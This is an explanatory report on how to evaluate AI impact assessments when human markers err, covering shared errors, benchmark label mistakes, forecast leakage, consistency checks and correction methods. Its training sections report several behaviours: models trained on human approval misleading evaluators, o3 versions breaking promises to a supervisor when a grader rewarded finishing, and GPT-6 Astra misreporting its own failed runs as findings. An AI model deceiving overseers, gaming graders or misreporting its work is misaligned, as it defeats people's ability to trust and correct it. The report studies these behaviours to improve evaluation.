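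Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. If the Mantoux results are treated as always right, the Tine test missed 4 of 18 cases (22%) in a school district but only 31 of 918 (3%) at a sanatorium. Hui and Walter estimated that it really missed about 3% of cases. Their estimates imply that about four of the 18 positive Mantoux results in the school district were false. When few people are ill, even a very good reference test produces enough false positives to make a new test seem to miss many cases.

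#### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

If the marker's error rates are known, some of the damage is reversible. In the main example, the marker flags 6.75% of changes, although only 5% are harmful. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, warned against reading the share of positive results as the true rate. The standard correction is

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

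which gives (0.0675 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 5%. The difficulty is finding out the marker's sensitivity and specificity, which normally takes some changes with known outcomes.

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing the true answers. Two yes-or-no tests on one group of people give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the rate of disease and two error rates for each test. A second group with a different rate of disease adds three proportions and only one unknown, which makes six of each. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the two tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible for a person and a language model, because the model learned from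 what people write.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate how often each of several observers errs when the right answers are unknown. The method starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rate. It then makes a new guess that gives more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. If two of three observers share mistakes, methods like this tend to make those two look more accurate than they are and the third less accurate. A panel of like-minded markers could therefore make an AI that disagrees with them look worse than it is.

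### Forecasts of size

Correlations shrink in a similar way. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the marker's, then under standard assumptions

r(AI, marker) = r(AI, truth) × r(marker, truth)

If the people marking an AI's forecasts were as accurate as the average forecasts that Evans and colleagues collected (a correlation of 0.28 with the truth), an AI whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth would score 0.25, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would score 0.14. Telling the two AIs apart would take roughly 60 times as many forecasts as it would with perfect marking. If the markers were as accurate as the economists' average in the typing experiment (0.77), the scores would be 0.69 and 0.39, and the AIs would be much easier to tell apart.

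If human markers overestimate the size of an effect, their error also distorts the AI's score. Behavioural scientists' average forecast for the nudge-unit trials was 4.98 percentage points, but the true average was 1.61. An AI that predicted 1.61 would appear to be off by more than 3 points if it were marked against that forecast, while one that predicted 4.98 would get full marks.

### When the AI and the marker make the same mistakes

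A human marker's errors lower an AI's score if they are independent of the AI's errors, and raise it if the AI makes the same ones. Suppose a marker is wrong about 41 of 100 changes. System X is wrong about 10, independently of the marker, and scores 57.2%. System Y is wrong about 30, and its score depends on how many of those errors the marker also makes.

| Y's 30 errors that the marker shares | Y's score |
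|---|---|
| 12.3 (expected by chance) | 53.6% |
| 15 | 59% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 30 | 89% |

Y makes three times as many mistakes as X, but it overtakes X if the marker shares just three more of Y's errors than expected by chance. If the marker shares all of Y's errors, Y looks far better than X.

For correlations, the formula gains a second term:

r(AI, marker) = r₁r₂ + c√(1 − r₁²)√(1 − r₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the AI's and the marker's correlations with the truth, and *c* is the correlation between their errors. With the marker whose correlation with the truth is 0.28, the weaker AI's score rises from 0.14 to 0.39 when *c* is 0.3. The stronger AI, whose errors are independent of the marker's, still scores 0.25.

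Medical tests can also look more accurate than they are when they share errors with the reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes an invented example of a test that detects 80% of cases but appears to detect 96%, because its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with those of a weak reference test. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in accuracy between two tests was often only slightly biased. It was badly distorted only when one test strongly shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

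That could easily happen when someone compares an AI system that repeats common opinion with one that has learned from measured outcomes. Language models learn a lot from human writing, and GPT-4 overestimated the effects in survey experiments, as people do. Nobody seems to have measured how often people and AI systems make the same errors about the effects of laws or code changes, so we don't know how big this problem is.

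Statistical corrections help less here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several corrections that assume independent errors, and all performed poorly when the errors were related. But *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

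### Wrong labels in AI benchmarks

Researchers have corrected some of the official answers in AI benchmarks, which shows what these errors do in practice. Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether an AI system can turn a question in English into a database query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one such benchmark and 62.8% of those they could check in another. One official query searched for weather near the wrong place because the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude.

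Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 examples and retested 16 AI systems. Some moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings on those 100 examples before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32. With 100 examples, chance may account for some of the movement.

Wrong labels also lower the measured accuracy of some kinds of system more than others. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. With the new labels, the accuracy of general-purpose models that can read images rose by 5–6%. Models trained in the traditional way, on labelled images, gained at most 1.2%, possibly because they had learned the labelling habits behind the original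 answers. The new scoring is also more lenient, because it accepts any of several correct labels for one image.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a system that seems to have scored higher because some official answers were wrong. They gave 114 models about 21,000 questions and looked for those where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer. That pattern usually meant that the official answer was wrong. One such answer was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. On the suspect questions, a high-scoring reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) matched the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The high-scoring model may have been trained on the official answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The method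 would miss any error that the strongest models share with the people who wrote the official answers.

In code review, the official answers can be correct but incomplete. Each of the 174 code changes in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has one known bug, but some may have others that nobody has recorded. The benchmark therefore counts other useful comments separately, so an AI reviewer can get credit for them. Automated tests can also miss errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes how researchers added many tests to a popular programming benchmark and exposed wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

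Some researchers already use expert opinion as the ground truth for the effects of policy. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) scores predictions of which groups will gain or lose from 206 bills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference answers by reading published expert analyses and converting them into "benefit" or "harm" labels. A high score therefore means that an AI system agrees with another AI system's reading of what experts wrote. Any misreadings add to the experts' own errors. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that medical tests look less accurate than they are when both the test and the reference depend on unreliable expert readings.

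*No Note Is an Island* (2026) instead scores both people and AI against estimated outcomes. It asks 12 people and several language models the same 40 questions about how five policies affected activity on a fact-checking system run by the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model estimates what would have happened without each policy. That estimate can also be wrong, but its errors don't come from the people's forecasts.

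### Training on human approval

Human marking can do more damage in training than in testing, because a model rewarded for agreeing with the marker can learn to predict the marker's answers. Random errors are a smaller danger. Suppose an AI system calculates a 90% chance that a change is harmful, and its marker is right 59% of the time, with random errors. Answering "harmful" will match the marker 57% of the time, and "harmless" 43% of the time. The system will learn slowly from such noisy rewards, but it still does best by giving the answer it thinks is more likely to be right.

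Predictable errors are worse, because a system that is good at predicting markers will learn to repeat them. If 60% of markers would call a particular harmful change harmless, perhaps because the damage is somewhere few people look, then the system is rewarded 60% of the time for answering "harmless" and only 40% of the time for answering "harmful".

Some developers already train policy tools on human ratings. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a language model tuned to match lay people's ratings of how severe, widespread and plausible different AI harms are. Human opinion is a reasonable target for severity, which is partly a question of values. But plausibility is a forecast, so a model trained to match the ratings will also learn people's mistakes about what is likely.

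*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers more direct evidence from models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. Human approval rose by up to 9.4% on question answering and 14.3% on programming, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before the training, often with complete confidence. When the researchers removed the flaws in the reward, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

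Much of the research on AI code review would not detect this problem. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) found that in most human evaluations, people judge whether review comments seem useful or clear, not whether the comments improved the code.

#### Models that follow the grader

Models can also learn to do what they expect a grader to reward, even when they have information that their developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader was the automated process that scored the model's work.

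1. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise made it possible to finish the task.

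| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version was honest depended almost entirely on what the grader supposedly preferred. A test with falsified reports gave a similar result. The model also sided more with the grader on harmless choices of coding style as training went on, while its preferences between users, company leaders and EU law changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

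The experiment covered one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the researchers had planted the beliefs themselves. It involved no human markers and no impact assessments. So the 87% is not an estimate of how often a released model would deceive anyone, and the experiment doesn't show that a model marked by people would learn their mistakes about policy. But it does make it harder to assume that a model with high marks is trying to be accurate.

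### When human marking works better

The agreement formula assumes that the marker is no better at checking an answer than at producing one. But when an assessment gives its reasons, the marker can check those too. Suppose an AI system warns that an online shop's fraud check will treat 500 euros as 500 pounds. A developer who would never have thought of the fraud check can open the file and see whether the warning is right.

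People do seem to be good at this when they can look up the evidence. In an earlier study by some of the ImageNet researchers, annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Jin and Zhu built an AI reviewer that tests official database queries step by step and explains what is wrong. Human experts confirmed 83–89% of its reports, and with its help they found 41.6% more errors in one benchmark than an earlier expert audit had.

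But a marker can't open a file to check whether rounded buttons will raise clicks by 0.2%. A good explanation may make a wrong forecast more convincing, as happened with the models trained on human approval. Checking an assessment line by line also doesn't reveal what it leaves out. If it omits the fraud check, the developer has to think of it unaided.

A panel can be much more accurate than a single marker if its members make different mistakes. If each marker is right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 67% of the time with five markers, 73% with 11 and 97% with 101. Real panels gain less because their members share errors, as the A/B testing practitioners did. Relying on the most senior person doesn't solve the problem. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician's diagnoses as error-free biases the estimates of everyone else's error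 rates.

A panel of human markers can sometimes show that an AI system is better than they are. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) worked out two limits in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*.

- The markers' average accuracy is at most roughly the square root of how often pairs of them agree, provided their correct answers tend to coincide.
- The AI's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's combined answer, provided that when the panel is wrong, the AI is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer.

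If the AI's minimum accuracy is above the people's maximum, the AI is more accurate than the average marker. Xu and colleagues used this comparison to conclude that some language models were probably more accurate than people at tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

The method would work poorly for impact assessments. Independent markers who are right 59% of the time agree with each other 52% of the time, and from that agreement the method can only show that their average accuracy is at most 72%. Even a perfect AI would need to be marked by a panel of about 11 such markers to score above 72%. The second limit also fails when the AI and the marker make the same errors. System Y was right only 70% of the time but scored 89%, because the marker made all 30 of the same errors.

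Human marking works best on questions that people answer well, such as which of two policies with clearly different effects is better. The average forecast of 30 experts correctly identified the better policy in 92% of such cases. If a marker were that accurate and its errors were independent, the 20-point gap between the two AI systems would shrink only to about 17 points. A ministry could reasonably use such a panel to check an AI system's choice between two very different programmes, but not its estimate of how much a reworded letter will achieve.

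### Markers who use AI

Giving the marker an AI assistant might help. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea by asking participants, mostly students at the University of Auckland, to forecast the results of a large experiment on how people react to colleagues who express anger. The experiment measured 24 effects on ratings such as competence and warmth. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them using either a GPT-4 chatbot or ordinary web searches. The study also included forecasts from GPT-4 alone and from 119 researchers.

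| Forecaster | Median squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Students before using the chatbot | 0.27 |
| Students after using the chatbot | 0.23 |
| Students before searching the web | 0.30 |
| Students after searching the web | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.09 |
| Researchers | 0.09 |

Access to GPT-4 improved the students' accuracy, but not significantly more than web searches did, and students with access were still much less accurate than GPT-4 alone. If they had been marking GPT-4's forecasts, many of their corrections would probably have made those forecasts worse. The study used an old model and people without special expertise, so expert markers with current tools may do better.

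In the two groups, the students' average first forecasts had correlations of 0.92 and 0.84 with the results, about as high as the researchers' 0.87. But their squared errors were 0.13 and 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the researchers' average. The students' averages could have been used to check a ranking of the effects, but not estimates of their size.

Even the researchers shared a bias. They expected people to judge angry women more harshly than angry men, but this difference did not reliably appear. If they had graded an AI system's predictions, they would have marked it down for correctly predicting little or no difference.

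AI help can also make the marker less independent. Suppose a marker who is right 59% of the time starts accepting the AI's answer in a random half of cases.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marker's accuracy without AI help | 59% | 59% |
| Marker's accuracy with AI help | 74.5% | 64.5% |
| AI's score without AI help for the marker | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| AI's score with AI help for the marker | 78.6% | 76.8% |

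With AI help, the marker becomes more accurate, and both AI systems appear to have improved by more than 20 points. But the gap between their scores halves, from 3.6 points to 1.8, so it is even harder to tell from the marks which system is better. Help from a different AI system would avoid some of this if it made different mistakes from the system being marked, though Dooskin's two Gemini models mostly made the same ones. Markers can protect their independence by writing down an answer before they see the AI's, as Lippert's students did, but that first answer is only as accurate as their unaided judgement.

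## What can be used to check AI impact assessments besides human judgement?

The most reliable way to check an AI impact assessment without relying on a marker's opinion is to measure the effect of the change. A team that can't measure the effect, or can't wait for it, can test the AI system on past changes, look for contradictions in its forecasts or try it out in a simulated world. Each method misses some kinds of change, and people still have to decide which effects matter.

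### Trials and staged releases

A randomized trial can show whether an AI system predicted the size of an effect correctly. Software companies can get much of the same information from a staged release. They give a change to a small share of users and extend it to more only if nothing goes wrong. If they choose the first users at random, everyone else serves as a control group.

Suppose an online shop with a million customers shows euro prices to a random 1% of them. If 3% of payments fail in that group and 1% fail among the other customers, the change probably raised the failure rate by about 2 percentage points. The shop can compare that figure with the AI system's forecast.

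Releasing a change to a small group first is a poor way to find rare failures. A bug that affects one customer in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of affecting anyone in a group of 10,000. A standard rule of thumb is that if *n* cases pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million customers with no failures, and the company would have to be able to notice every failure. A small release can also miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as a database that handles 1% of the traffic but not all of it.

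Governments too can introduce some reforms in stages. A ministry that can't start a programme everywhere at once could choose the order of regions by lottery and use the regions still waiting as the control group. The comparison ends when the last region joins, so it can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

### Forecasts recorded before the outcome

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the gold standard for testing a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, wait, and score the answers. This can take months or years.

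A recorded prediction must name an outcome, a deadline and a source of data. For example, an AI system might predict that server logs will show the median checkout taking 50–100 milliseconds longer in the week after full release.

Scoring a system fairly also requires testing it on many unrelated changes. Suppose 20 economic forecasts all depend on whether there is a recession, which has a 50% chance. A well-calibrated system answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A system that answers as if a recession were certain has a 50% chance of a perfect score, 0, and a 50% chance of the worst possible score, 1. Its expected score is 0.5, which is worse, but it may well come top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues warn about this kind of gambling.

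A recorded forecast of a proposal's effects can't be scored if nobody adopts the proposal. If the effects take ten years to appear, the company will have replaced the AI system that made the forecast long before then.

### Past changes with hidden results

A quicker test is to show an AI system an old change and compare its assessment with the known result. This test is unreliable if the system already has the result, which can leak to it in several ways.

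- **Training data.** Developers' stated knowledge cutoffs are only rough guides. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when they told it that its knowledge ran to November. They could not rule out a good guess from earlier reports. A model's release date is a safer limit.
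- **Web searches.** Restricting a search to old pages doesn't fully work, because websites update pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages using newer information. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
- **The choice of question.** If someone in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth lived to 100 and says the answer is known, it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if a team builds its test only from changes that caused incidents, a system can score well by always predicting trouble.

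Even a partial leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original, so the Brier score falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If a forecast made without leaked information gives a harmful change a 40% chance of doing harm, its Brier score is 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.09.

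A common check for leaks is to see whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can't identify leaks. They gave five leading models only questions whose answers came after the models' cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff.

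Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at the model's training cutoff, since accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with an older one whose training ended before any of the outcomes, provided the older model's accuracy fades in the same way.

Asking a model to ignore what it learned after the forecast date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper's method instead checks the date of each claim in the model's reasoning. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, uses 1,417 past questions and replaces live searches with a fixed library of 15 million documents.

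In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used four guards to stop information from after the forecast date leaking to the forecasting system: date limits on searches, a language model that screened the results, date limits on data tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. An audit still found a leakage rate of 1.5%. When Murphy let the system see later information, its score on market questions rose by 14 points on a 100-point scale. About half of that gain probably came from the market price, which the system also saw in that test.

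Version control makes it easy to find past code changes for testing AI impact assessments, but a later edit may reveal what an earlier one broke. To prevent this, a team has to restore the code to its state before the change and remove later edits, bug reports and discussions. Even then, good results on old changes may not carry over to a new kind of change.

### Contradictions between forecasts

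A team can sometimes show that a forecast is wrong without knowing the outcome. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance that a change will break the checkout, a 50% chance that refunds will break if the checkout does, and a 25% chance that both will break. The first two figures imply a 15% chance for both, so at least one of the three is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks in 2023 for systems too capable for people to mark, and found that GPT-4 failed simple ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters' results on ten checks with their Brier scores. Violations of the conditional rule in the checkout example had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Violations of the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite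 add up to 100% were much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The combined figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the other two. A gambler could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the stake by splitting it equally between three bets.

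Across 15 models, those that ranked higher on consistency also tended to rank higher on accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold. A team could test for this by adding an irrelevant fact to the description of a code change and seeing whether the forecast moves.

Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass certain consistency checks, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Improving accuracy seems to help consistency more than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which training a model on real outcomes made it more consistent, although consistency was not the target. Failing a check should therefore count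 against an assessment more than passing counts in its favour, especially if the developer trained the model to pass.

Consistency checks work even for distant effects and for proposals that nobody has adopted. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 of them on questions about events up to 2028. For a proposed law, a team can ask the AI system separately for the outcome with the law, the outcome without it and the law's effect, then check whether the effect matches the difference between the two outcomes. But these checks can't reveal an effect that the AI system left out.

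### Simulated worlds

Lee and colleagues can replay the same Freeciv game many times with and without a change, and average the results to measure the change's true effect within the game.

Replays also measure the true chance of rare events. Lee and colleagues later added Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, and ran it 1,000 times from each starting point. They asked 24 models 940 questions about events that had at most a 5% chance of happening. The true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If an AI system overestimates the chance of rare code failures by as much, it will give developers many warnings about failures that almost never happen.

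Some errors in forecasts of these games also appear in forecasts of real events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a quarter of outcomes should be above their 75th percentile. In Freeciv, 56% of outcomes were above it for forecasts made 150 turns ahead. In historical data on American measles cases, 82% were above it for forecasts made 20 weeks ahead. Alexander argues that moving from plain to causal questions may make forecasting harder by a similar amount in games and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. This is plausible, but results from a game can't confirm it.

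A simulation can produce only the effects that its rules allow. If the designers of a city game left out black markets, no tax in the game will create one. The models also see a written report instead of the full state of the game, so some of their errors may be due to missing information.

A more realistic option for software teams is to send the same recorded requests to the old and new versions of a program and compare the results. This can show that a change makes the program miscalculate tax, but not that customers dislike the change, because the recorded requests don't include their reactions to it.

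### Correcting many marks with a few outcomes

Measuring outcomes is often expensive, while opinions from people or AI systems are cheap. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that uses a small set of measured outcomes to correct a large set of predictions. To estimate an average, the formula given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is, in words,

estimate = λ × (average mark in unmeasured cases) + average of (outcome − λ × mark) in measured cases

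Here λ is the weight given to the marks. Marks that are too generous raise the first term and lower the second by the same amount on average, so the error cancels out.

Suppose an AI system has assessed 10,000 code changes, and a marker has approved or rejected every assessment. A team picks 400 of the changes at random and measures their effects.

| | Assessment was right | Assessment was wrong | Total |
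|---|---|---|---|
| Marker approved | 276 | 44 | 320 |
| Marker rejected | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 288 | 112 | 400 |

The marker approved 80% of these assessments, but only 72% were right, so the approval rate was 8 percentage points too high. If the marker approved 81% of the other 9,600, the estimated share of correct assessments with λ = 1 is 81 − 8 = 73%.

The variance of the estimate is

λ² × Var(mark) / 9,600 + Var(outcome − λ × mark) / 400

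With λ = 1, the variance is 0.154/9,600 + 0.134/400, or about 0.00035. The standard error is its square root, 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

| Method | Estimated accuracy of the AI system | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the 9,600 marks | 81% | ±0.8 points |
| Use only the 400 measured outcomes | 72% | ±4.4 points |
| Combine them, λ = 1 | 73% | ±3.7 points |
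| Combine them, λ = 0.68 (the best weight here) | 73% | ±3.4 points |

The first margin is misleadingly small because it ignores the marker's mistakes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating predictions as true outcomes leads researchers to plan studies that are too small. With the best weight, the marks are as useful as about 250 extra measured outcomes.

Marks that correlate weakly with outcomes improve the estimate only slightly. With many unmeasured cases and the best weight, the margin shrinks to √(1 − r²) of its original size, where *r* is the correlation between marks and outcomes. A correlation of 0.28, like that of the pooled social science forecasts, would reduce the margin by only 4%, while a correlation of 0.77 would reduce it by 36%. With very few measured outcomes, the marks can make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues,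 2025) showed that, for normally distributed data, the marks help only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), where *n* is the number of measured outcomes. At a correlation of 0.28, a team would need at least 15 measured outcomes.

The measured cases must be a random sample. If the team measures only the changes it released, the correction won't apply to the ones it rejected.

A similar method can make trials cheaper. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) uses several AI models to predict each participant's outcome with and without the treatment, then combines the predictions with the real results. Biased predictions don't bias the estimated effect, because the treatment is assigned at random. The method matched the precision of a standard analysis with up to 20% fewer participants, though in samples cut to 75 people.

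### AI judges

An AI judge can mark thousands of assessments quickly, but it has its own biases. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes studies in which AI judges favoured longer answers, or changed their choice when researchers swapped the order of the answers.

Judges also tend to prefer their own answers. A strong model may do so because its answers are better, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

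In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models given tasks from the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better work by people.

AI judges that run their own tests can misread the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on text length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

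A team can reduce some of these biases by hiding who wrote each assessment and showing the judge every pair in both orders. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying who wrote an answer can bias a judge. A judge from another developer may share fewer mistakes with the system it marks. Prediction-powered inference can correct the judge's average error, whatever its cause, but can't show which individual marks are wrong.

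### Changes that are hard to check

If a change permanently deletes customers' files, a staged release only limits how many customers lose them. A team can test the change on a copy of the data first. For rare harms, the team can count near misses, such as how often a safety limit stopped a faulty payment, though near misses may have different causes from the worst accidents.

When effects take years to appear, early results can stand in for later ones if there is evidence that they predict the long-term outcome. Early results can also mislead, as when a bug at Bing raised revenue by giving people worse search results.

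**Unmeasured effects.** Auditors could not check 44% of the predictions in the British environmental statements described earlier. If a team decides before the change what to record, it may avoid some of these gaps.

Researchers can't always withhold a change from a comparison group. A company can't ethically leave half its customers exposed to a known security hole, and METR struggled to find developers willing to work without AI. It may still be acceptable to randomize the order in which people receive the change.

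For these changes, a team may have to rely on the AI system's record on similar changes with measurable effects. That record is weaker evidence when those changes are less similar to the one being assessed.

### What people still need to decide

If showing prices in euros raises a shop's sales by 2% and complaints by 5%, the shop can't decide whether to keep the change by measurement alone. People have to choose which outcomes count, whose losses matter most and how much risk is acceptable. They should make these choices before seeing the results, or they may pick whichever metric improved.

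People also have to look for effects missing from the AI system's list. Staff who answer customer complaints may notice a problem that no dashboard records. It also takes expertise to judge whether an old change resembles a new one, or whether a simulation includes what matters. These judgements can be wrong, so a team should record them and check them where it can.

### A procedure for reviewing AI assessments of code changes

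A software team could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are only starting points.

1. **Choose the outcomes.** The team agrees what counts as harm, such as failed payments, lost data or slower pages, and how long to watch for it, perhaps 30 days.
2. **Record the forecast.** Before release, the AI system lists the parts of the software at risk, with a probability and expected size for each problem. The team saves this list and doesn't edit it.
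3. **Look for contradictions.** The team asks related questions in separate sessions, including the chance of each problem with and without the change. It investigates gaps of more than 10 percentage points.
4. **Get an independent opinion.** A reviewer writes down the likely problems before seeing the AI system's list, then checks its specific claims by reading the code or running tests.
5. **Compare the two versions.** The team sends the same recorded requests to the old and new code. It also tests flagged changes in an isolated copy before anyone fixes them, so that a correct warning doesn't later look like a false alarm.
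6. **Release in stages.** The change goes to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and the system reverses it automatically if failures pass a set limit. Changes that can't be reversed need a tested backup and a named person's approval first.
7. **Follow up a random sample.** The team investigates half of the flagged changes and 5% of the rest in full. In the totals, it counts each flagged change twice and each of the others 20 times, to make up for the different sampling rates.
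8. **Score against outcomes.** The team calculates precision, recall and Brier scores, and compares them with a rule that always predicts the base rate. It searches incident logs and customer complaints for problems that were on nobody's list. Recall will be uncertain at first: if a simple random sample contains only 20 harmful changes, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.
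9. **Correct the cheap marks.** Human or AI judges mark the remaining assessments, and the team uses the measured sample to correct the average, taking the different sampling rates into account.
10. **Retest each new model.** Before switching models, the team tries the new one on changes whose results appeared after its release, or after its stated cutoff plus a few months if it is too new for that. The model sees the code as it was before each change and has no access to later records.
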